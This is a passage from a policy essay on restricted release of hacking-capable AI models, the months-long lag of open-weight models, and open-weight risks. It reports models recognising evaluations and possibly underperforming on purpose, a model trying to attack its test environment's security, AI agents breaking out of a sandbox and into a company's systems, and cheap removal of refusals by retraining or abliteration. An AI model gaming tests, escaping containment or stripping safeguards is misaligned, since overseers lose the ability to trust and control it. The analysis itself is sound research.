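Outsiders have trouble checking Anthropic's claims. In June, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic answers that publishing an unpatched flaw could help attackers. For findings that it has reported or plans to report, it instead publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the underlying text. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. A match is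 good evidence that Anthropic did not rewrite the finding afterwards, but it does not show that the flaw was serious.

### Who gets protected first

When release is restricted, AI companies decide which defenders get the best tools. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). AI companies also have a commercial interest in selective access, because it lets them sell a model they consider too dangerous for the open market. A security firm that gets access may be able to offer services that its rivals cannot.

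Anthropic's best reply is that people do not need Mythos to benefit from it. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every small business that installs the update is safer. But the business still has to find flaws in any software it wrote and in its network setup. Anthropic has since published its admission criteria and let individuals apply. It also suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large cybersecurity projects of this kind.

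At first, most defenders had to wait for access. Glasswing had about 200 members in June, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so at most about one in a thousand had direct access. Anthropic said it was expanding as fast as it safely could. The October programme is much easier for a small organisation to enter, at least at the Defense tier.

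A foreign organisation, such as a power company, could also pass every check and still lose access for reasons unrelated to its conduct. Ten days after the June expansion, the US ban on use by foreign nationals took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, which frustrated Anthropic's cybersecurity customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

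Vetting also fails if outsiders can get in. News outlets reported that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. In the earlier worked example, one compromised account multiplied the expected harm from a restricted release by 10,000. The 150 organisations that Anthropic added in June had to meet security requirements to join. For Red Team Access, Anthropic now asks for phishing-resistant logins, devices that the organisation controls, background checks and limits on outgoing network traffic. These precautions are sensible, but applicants themselves attest to them, so a careless or dishonest organisation could still let outsiders in.

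### When models recognise a test

Developers rely largely on tests to decide whether to restrict a model and whether to widen access later. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

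The model may have considered the possibility without changing its behaviour. But researchers would want to compare runs in which the model was suspicious with runs in which it was not. If it expressed suspicion in 96% of runs, only about 40 in a thousand would remain for comparison, too few to study rare misconduct. In some of those, the model might have been suspicious without saying so.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra illustrate how hard it is to judge a model's safety before giving people access. One test tempted models to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. The difference could come from better training or from Astra being better at recognising traps. Monitoring Astra in real use provides evidence about how it behaves in ordinary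 work, but OpenAI can collect that evidence only after giving people access.

Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), also covers models recognising tests and deliberately underperforming, in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model can hide a dangerous skill but cannot fake one, so high scores are stronger evidence than low ones. Bad behaviour in a test is likewise stronger evidence than good behaviour, so OpenAI had better grounds for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra than a developer has for releasing a model that passes every test.

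### Withholding discoveries in cryptography

A developer may also have to decide whether to publish what a model discovers. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. The agency wanted a small team to coordinate any further work with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*.

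Anthropic and OpenAI responded on 5 December with *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They announced no pause and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, she argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses soon, a pause would leave defenders less time to develop replacements. That time matters more than it does for an ordinary software flaw, because every program that relies on a broken cryptographic method has to switch to a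 new one.

A pause would make more sense if the discoveries were unlikely to occur elsewhere and the companies could not keep them secret. The joint statement is closer to Goldwasser's position because it restricts the details but lets the companies continue. But while the findings are restricted, most cryptographers cannot judge which methods need replacing, or how soon.

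## How fast a restricted capability spreads

Goldwasser's argument about cryptography also applies to hacking. A developer can restrict its own model, but it cannot stop others from building one as good. A rival can make the same progress independently, wait until training becomes cheap enough to afford, or train its own model on the outputs of the developer's public models. Someone can also steal the weights, which avoids the need to train a model.

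### Independent progress, cheaper training and theft

The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, rapidly improved its models' hacking skills in the summer of 2026. It released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, in June and announced its successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, both use the same base model. Z.ai said the improvement came from further training on longer and more varied tasks. A company with a good general model may therefore need only months of extra training to reach a capability that another company has restricted.

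The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls over time, because chips get cheaper and improved algorithms need less computing. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described an "access effect", in which more organisations can afford that level each year, and a "performance effect", in which every organisation gets better performance for the same money.

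Suppose a model costs $900 million to train, and the cost of training an equally good one falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, anyone with $100 million can train one. But a company that still spends $900 million can then train a model that would have cost $8.1 billion at the start. The leader can therefore stay ahead indefinitely while its old capabilities keep reaching more people. The spread of those old capabilities matters more for misuse, because a model that can break into a hospital's computer systems remains dangerous after a better one appears.

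Running a model gets cheaper too. A 2025 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that pattern held for hacking, people could run a model like Mythos Preview at home by about April 2027. However, the analysis covered general performance, and a small model may be worse at long attacks.

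Theft has no such delay, because a thief who copies the weights gets the whole model at once, without the classifiers and monitoring that surround the hosted version. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of such theft.

The size of a model's weights offers some protection against theft. Copying the 5.6 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about 12 hours at one gigabit per second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, it would take about 52 days, which gives security staff much longer to notice. Public release makes little difference to the risk of theft as long as the weights stay on the same computers, although each new data centre that hosts them is another place to steal them from.

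### Distillation through public access

Distillation depends on access much more directly, because the rival needs only the model's answers and never its weights.

Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of training its models on Claude's answers, collected through almost 29 million exchanges. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, the total would cost about $1.45 million at Mythos 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, a small fraction of the cost of developing a leading model. The allegation rests on Anthropic's own account records, and Anthropic competes with Alibaba. Even if the count is exact, it doesn't show how much Alibaba's models improved as a result.

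The White House has made a similar claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, and some experts doubt it. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz argues that distillation from Claude, probably mostly from Fable, clearly contributed to the model's gains but explains nowhere near all of them. Mowshowitz attributes many of the gains to the model's size, 2.8 trillion weights, and notes that a preliminary estimate of its general ability was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

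The dates also make it hard to attribute most of Kimi K3's capability to Fable 5. Because of the export ban, Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days when Kimi K3 appeared. Moonshot could have gathered millions of answers in that time, but it would also have needed time to train on them. Older Claude models had been available for much longer. The fact that Kimi K3 was on trend is weaker evidence against distillation than it looks, because earlier Chinese models may also have benefited from distillation.

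Public release makes distillation easier because a rival can collect many of the model's answers while hiding among ordinary customers. A programme with 200 vetted members gives a rival neither advantage. Anthropic therefore prevented most distillation from Mythos Preview by keeping it restricted. When it released Fable 5, the public version of the newer Mythos 5, it gave rivals access to that model's answers on every subject its safeguards allowed.

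Those safeguards still limit what a rival can copy. Fable passes requests for exploits to a weaker model, so someone distilling Fable would collect the weaker model's answers on that subject. This fits Kimi K3's results, which are much better on general tasks than on exploit development. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests distillation as an explanation. But general skill is a good basis for hacking, and a company can add the remaining skills itself, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

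### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the earliest closed model with about the same score as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) applies this method to hacking and estimates a gap of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

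The short end of the range comes from 70 tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw or reverse-engineering a compiled program. AISI gave the models five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. The long end comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one of these, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was about five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on The Last Ones.

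AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup for their best performance. It also warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Other estimates fall in or near the same range. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, compared models by the length of hacking task they could complete and put open ones 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged in September that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best US models on a combination of cyber tests. Those US models included some that only vetted users could access, as Kumari (2026) notes in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate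 back in focus*.

In October, however, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the same model 6 to 7 months behind. They used an Epoch AI index, built from about 15 cyber benchmarks, that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and places every model on one scale. Most of the benchmarks test how well a model constructs exploits. Mythos Preview had improved more on that skill than on most others, so an index that emphasises it tends to show a wider gap.

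Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the gap in general ability had averaged four months since January 2026. An earlier Epoch analysis, from October 2025, had found a gap of about three months. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro further behind, at eight months across several fields. The Decoder reported in *China is falling behind in the AI race* that CAISI saw the gap widening, while an independent index showed it holding fairly steady.

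| Source of estimate | Open-weight model | Basis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Releases of January to September 2025 | Cyber tests | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | Length of hacking task | 5.7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Several cyber tests combined | About 4 months |
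| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index, mostly exploits | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |

All of these figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level an open model has reached now, but a developer deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know how long others will take to match it. *How far behind are open models?* discusses this problem and a statistical bias that could make the gap look longer than it is. The first model to pass a given score often got lucky on the test, and if researchers test more closed models than open ones, the closed models get more chances to be lucky.

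When progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of months also means a bigger difference in ability. Mowshowitz made this point in writing that the gap is fewer months than before but "the months are denser now." If the length of hacking task that the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model 4 to 7 months behind can handle tasks between a third and a little over half as long.

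### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together a week after its release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it was better than GLM-5.2 but well short of the leading closed models. AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' outer safeguards for the comparison, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary subscriber would get.

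| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws through which the model ran its own code | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3's score of 32.2% came entirely from intermediate achievements such as crashing the program or reading its memory, and it never took full control. However, it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, which no open-weight model in AISI's earlier comparison had done. It averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that Opus 4.6, a model about five months older, had managed. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

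Attempts like these are cheap. In AISI's July tests, a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same number of tokens would cost $800 or more at GPT-6.2 Astra's full list price. The Opus figure is far lower, probably because companies charge much less for text that a model reads repeatedly. Even at $85 an attempt, a success rate of one in ten would mean a cost of $850 per completed attack.

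An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though V4-Pro got less far, so the saving is smaller than the prices suggest. On short tasks that both models could solve every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. For work that a weaker model can do reliably, a lower price may matter more to a criminal than a few months' difference in ability.

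### Why long attacks show a wider gap

A small difference in reliability per step becomes a large difference in success over a long attack. If one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 94%, the first would finish 52% of 32-step attacks and the second only 14%. Researchers who tested single steps would therefore match the weaker model to a more recent rival than researchers who tested whole attacks.

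Memorized training data helps models more on short tasks. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code memorized from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original code can spot the change, but this doesn't help it in a network that testers built privately. Irregular saw closed models use memorized code in the same way, so memorization inflates the scores of both open and closed models and does not by itself show that the true gap between them is wider.

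GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 long attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

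AISI treats its long attack tests as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has far fewer of them. A model that stalls at step 11 may lack the hacking skill for step 12, or it may have failed to follow its plan. The difference matters for forecasting because a rival could fix poor planning with general training unrelated to security, and the hacking ability would then appear quite suddenly.

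### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, they would reach the same level between 7 August and 7 November.

Kimi K3 came too early and was not good enough, at least at exploits. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 as a hosted service on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for about two more weeks because of the model's hacking ability. That puts the download roughly 20 weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

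*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), published on behalf of Anthropic on 29 September, says that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In its ExploitBench tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning people about open weights, but less interest in announcing that a competitor has matched its restricted model. CAISI's four-month estimate also supports the claim, since counting back four months from 14 August gives a date one week after Mythos Preview was announced.

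Lee and Barry's estimate does not. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's launch was mid-January to mid-February, when the best closed models were well below Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was still the top open-weight model on Lee and Barry's index in mid-October, so by that measure no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview six months after its announcement. Irregular's results on long attacks are also more consistent with a wider gap.

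The prediction was therefore right for building exploits from known flaws, where an open-weight model caught up near the early end of the predicted range. The evidence is much weaker that one had caught up by early November at carrying out a long attack alone. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released at the end of the period, is the stronger model in general, but Moonshot had left cybersecurity data out of its training.

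By the time Z.ai had caught up with Mythos Preview on one important skill, Anthropic's partners had a better model, Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to them in June. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78% for Mythos 5. This is the performance effect that Pilz, Heim and Brown described. It gives defenders a continuing advantage in finding new flaws, but it does little for a hospital that has not yet fixed flaws already found.

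### Using the interval to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, called this delay an "adaptation buffer". It begins when a leading developer first reaches a dangerous capability and ends when that capability becomes widely available. Toner argued that trying to stop the capability from ever spreading is unrealistic and would require heavy-handed control. She proposed that governments and companies instead assume it will spread and use the buffer to make society harder to harm.

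Defenders can use the buffer only once they know about the capability, and ideally have it themselves. Glasswing's launch partners had about 20 weeks before GLM-5.3 became available to download. The 150 organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June had about 12 weeks, and those outside the United States lost some of that time to the export ban. Most organisations had no direct access. When GLM-5.2 came out, security researcher Joshua Saxe had already argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers were gaining powerful open models while the restrictions on Mythos kept the best model from defenders.

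For a software company with plenty of engineers, 20 weeks can be enough to fix far more security bugs than usual. Mozilla fixed 423 in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. But volunteer projects had patched only about one in eight reported flaws by 2 November.

A patch protects users only once they install it. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix because some people update slowly, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). But Firefox's code is public, so an attacker could find the flaw by comparing the new version with the old one and working out why the code changed.

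*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 created working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. In an Anthropic experiment, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws, one of them recent and in Chrome, into an exploit. This took eight hours, required 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and cost $20.40.

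These were controlled tests, but they suggest that once an open model can write exploits, the length of the buffer matters less than how quickly defenders install each fix, which they may have only days to do. Browsers can update themselves fairly quickly, but hospitals often can't because they have to check that an update won't interrupt care. The nonprofit SaferAI makes the same point in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, saying that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Such organisations would do better to use the buffer for measures that work against unknown flaws, such as making backups and separating critical machines from the rest of the network.

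An open model also helps defenders whom the restricted programmes left out. Z.ai said in August that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high-severity or critical. But these flaws add to the same unpatched backlog.

Biology is harder to plan for, partly because the AISI figures apply only to hacking. The best available guide is the gap in general ability, which averaged about four months in 2026. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall and found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models did.

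Few biological defences can be ready in four to six months. The first Covid-19 vaccines took a record time of almost 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to first authorisation. Developers could start only because they knew which virus they were fighting. Improving ventilation in public buildings or setting up a network to detect new pathogens takes years. A government could do some things in that time, such as buying protective equipment or pressing companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, if factories and screening systems already exist.

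Biological attacks require materials and laboratory skill, which gives defenders more time than they have against cyberattacks, but nobody knows how much more. Governments would therefore have to start building the defences that take longer to build based on forecasts, years before any developer announces a model that makes them necessary.

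## What changes when anyone can download the weights

For about two weeks in August 2026, Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 only as a hosted service and could ban anyone who misused it. After Z.ai published the weights, anyone banned from its service could run the model elsewhere.

### The controls that end with a download

Most of a developer's controls over a hosted model run on the developer's computers, so someone who downloads the weights gets the model without those controls.

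| Control | On the developer's service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can search requests and answers for signs of misuse | The developer sees nothing, because the requests go to someone else's computer |
| Rate limits | The developer caps how much one account can do | Only the user's hardware sets a limit |
| Classifiers | They check requests and answers | The user can leave them out |
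| Updated safeguards | A fix reaches every user at once | A fix reaches only people who choose to install it |
| Bans | The developer closes the account | There is no account to close |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Copies keep working, and people can pass them on |
| Trained refusals | The model declines some requests, and the developer can strengthen this with more training | The refusals come with the weights, but the user can remove them |

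Toh and Jain point out that a developer keeps these controls over its own hosted version. Many ordinary users may still prefer that version, but someone planning an attack can choose a downloaded copy without the controls.

A developer can publish a hosted model's weights later, but cannot recall them once they are published. If the risks are unclear, waiting a month forfeits a month of benefits, while a mistaken release can do harm for years. In the earlier worked example, a complete failure of the public safeguards raised expected harm from $10 million to $50 million a year. Repairing a hosted model after a month would limit the extra harm to about $3.3 million. With open weights, the extra $40 million would recur every year until defences improved or attackers moved on to a better model. These figures overstate the difference for very large models, which fewer people can run.

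### How people remove refusals

A model refuses a request because safety training has adjusted its weights to make refusal likely. Anyone who has the weights can reverse this with more training. This is cheap because they only have to undo the safety training, which is a small part of what went into the model. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid it in a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion weights for less than $200, and others who needed only about 100 training examples.

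People can also edit the weights directly to suppress refusals, a technique called abliteration. Free software can now do this in minutes. In May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered this way, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Many of these models are probably too small to do much damage.

Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI, cites evidence that further training on harmless data can do this. A company that adapts a model for customer service may therefore make it less safe without noticing.

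Most people who download a model will never try to remove its refusals, but this offers little protection. Suppose 10,000 people download it and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of removing the refusals and posting the result. The chance that at least one of them does so is more than 99.99%. After that, people with no technical skill can download the altered version.

Some hosted services also let customers train a model further, and researchers have used this to remove a closed model's protections. But the developer can at least detect the attempt and close the account.

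### What testers got from leading open models

Tests of recent open-weight models suggest that attackers often don't need to remove a model's safeguards. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten exploit-development tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. It also gave more detailed answers to sensitive biology questions than the US models in the comparison, though it answered fewer of the questions than other Chinese models did.

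The nonprofit SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web. SaferAI's result and CAISI's are compatible if GLM-5.2 mainly refuses when the user states a harmful purpose, which an attacker can leave out.

Other open models were no harder to misuse. UK AISI and CAISI had already found this for Kimi K3 in their joint test, and AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied when asked a few more times. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Their study was for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but the government tests of other open models also showed weak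 safeguards.

CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, so its results are a minimum estimate of what an attacker could get from the model. The results also reflect how much effort Z.ai put into refusals. Stronger refusals would stop more casual users, but not people willing to alter the model or download an altered copy.

### What developers, platforms and hosts can still do

A developer has the most control before it publishes the weights. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai recommends worst-case testing, in which testers retrain a copy to be as dangerous as they can make it and compare it with models that are already available. OpenAI did this in biology and cybersecurity for gpt-oss, its open-weight model released in August 2025. These tests are much more informative than tests of the unaltered model, especially for large models. The framework cites evidence that the gap in dangerous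 ability between models with and without safeguards widens with size. But testers can only use the methods they know, and people will keep finding better ones after the release.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Studies cited in the framework found that models that never learned this material resist later retraining far better than models that learned it and then had safety training, and perform just as well on unrelated tasks. However, a user can give the model the missing information in a document or let it search the web, and a more capable model will probably make better use of what it finds. Researchers also don't know exactly which material produces which abilities, so filtering is more promising for specialised biology than for hacking, which relies heavily on general programming skill. Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which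 may have limited the model's hacking ability without removing it.

Methods for removing knowledge after training are less reliable. Researchers have undone leading methods and recovered the removed knowledge by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. A newer method confines risky abilities to separate parts of the network, which the developer can leave out of the release, but so far researchers have shown this only in small models.

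Releasing weights in stages gives defenders time to prepare. Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened the hosted service, and published the weights last. That last step is as irreversible as an immediate release. A developer can instead give the weights only to approved researchers, as Meta did with its first Llama model in February 2023, but a single dishonest or careless recipient can make them public. Someone posted the Llama weights publicly about a week later.

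Sites such as Hugging Face can remove dangerous versions of a model or check who downloads them. This makes altered models harder to find, but people can share copies elsewhere, and research shows that altered versions often lose the original's restrictions on use. Licences are also hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for military purposes.

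Companies that host a model have more control over its use because they run it for their customers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Much of the demand for such a large model may therefore go to other hosts, which could run classifiers and ban customers as the developer does. Rules requiring hosts to do this could prevent much ordinary misuse. They would work less well against someone who rents servers and installs the model themselves, because the cloud provider may see only who is paying.

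The cost of hardware is a real but temporary obstacle. Even compressed to 1.4 terabytes, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill about ten of Nvidia's H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. Renting sixteen chips, to leave enough memory to run the model, would cost about $1,500 a day at an assumed $4 per chip per hour. Most people wouldn't spend that on a whim, but a ransomware group could afford it. The hardware needed also shrinks as smaller models catch up with larger ones, which has taken about a year or less for general ability.

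### Proposals for release in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes that a model be only as open as its developer can show to be safe. Most models would remain free to download. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Others could experiment in a sandbox without receiving the weights. National AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and tests.

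Özcan and colleagues argue for shared standards because one company can publish what another considers dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure that danger, so the two models may not have been equally risky, but no common test existed to compare their risks.

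The November 2026 framework is more specific about how to decide. Developers consider what the model can do, who could misuse it, where people will use it and how well society could withstand the harm. They then place the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even if people alter the model maliciously, so the developer may publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with precautions, such as staged release, access for vetted users or hosting the model while evaluation continues.
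- **Red:** the risk is unacceptable, so the developer suspends or postpones release.

Because open-weight models have fewer safeguards, an ability that is acceptable in a hosted model may be too dangerous in an open one. A model could move from the red zone to the yellow zone as defences improve. But if a developer publishes a model's weights and then discovers that the model belongs in the red zone, the developer can only help others limit the damage.

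Z.ai is a leading open-weight developer, so its acceptance that some weights should stay unpublished is significant. But the framework lets developers judge their own models, and presents Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged approach. Fasano and colleagues' results suggest that the staging did little to make the published model's refusals effective. Toh and Jain would instead have an independent body assign models to tiers, and prohibit public downloads of the most capable ones. That would be a more credible check, provided that developers in every major country had to accept it.

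### The case for open weights

Privacy is one of the strongest reasons to publish weights. Companies and political activists can run a model on their own computers without sending confidential data to the developer. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) describes a dissident planning a protest, whose requests to a hosted model could end up with the authorities. Hosted services also often require a credit card, which many people in authoritarian countries can't get. Gladstein, who has worked with the Human Rights Foundation on AI training, also describes activists using AI to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents.

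Gladstein concedes that models small enough to run on a phone are still too weak to be the assistants that activists need. Larger models often require a rented server, whose owner might also hand over data. Privacy will matter more as people trust AI with more of their work, but this is a stronger reason to publish better small models than to publish the most dangerous models, which few individuals could run privately.

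Open weights also make users less dependent on a few suppliers. AISI notes that a provider can't change or withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded. When US export controls took Claude Fable 5 offline in June, a foreign hospital using an open-weight model could have kept using it. People can also adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect. These benefits grow as organisations rely more on AI, but a provider also can't withdraw a model from a criminal who has downloaded it.

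Researchers need the weights for some work on how models reach their answers, and outsiders can check a developer's claims more thoroughly if they have the whole model. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, warned in Krywko's article that weights alone can leave the training data and development history hidden. The need to study models increases as they become more dangerous, but vetted researchers could do much of this work under controlled access. However, a developer might refuse access to its critics.

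Open weights can help defenders, as Hugging Face found in July. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, closed models blocked the company's investigation, so it used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A company under attack can't wait days or weeks for a developer to approve vetted access. Defenders who apply in advance could avoid some of this delay, but many won't expect to need access. As models improve, the benefit to defenders will depend more on how quickly they can act on what a model finds, and hospitals and vaccine producers are still slow to act.

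Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they help prevent a mass concentration of power (MIT Technology Review, cited in *Media Monitor*, 2026). This argument becomes more important as models become more capable, because a company or government with sole control of a very capable model could gain a large advantage over everyone else. But running many copies of a model takes many chips, so the largest companies and states would still benefit most from published weights. Authoritarian governments can use the models too. A February 2026 essay, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, argues that China and Russia already use open models for surveillance, although it also calls open models an important public good.

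### Aguirre's argument and the replies to it

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that AGI should not be built until people can be sure of controlling it. In *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that once AGI became widely available, through a release or a leak, any guardrails would be "as good as gone", because someone would soon remove them and share the modified model. The evidence since then supports this prediction, and more capable models give people more reason to remove the guardrails.

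Aguirre argues that AGI without guardrails would put criminals, terrorists and rogue states on an equal footing with governments. Defenders would have AGI too, but Aguirre thinks the United States and its allies would gain less from it because they already have excellent scientists. This argument is more convincing for biological weapons than for hacking, since many hospitals and volunteer software projects have little security expertise and would gain a lot from AGI.

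The most speculative step is that AGI would spread like an invasive species, by acquiring money and computers, protecting itself and making copies. The OpenAI models that escaped their sandbox in July showed that a model can get out of a test environment, but not that it can survive for long without human help. Today's largest models also need many expensive chips for every copy, which makes them harder to hide. Future models could be better at surviving on their own and small enough to hide more easily. The November framework leaves out loss of control because it found no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. The argument about misuse does not depend on AGI spreading this way.

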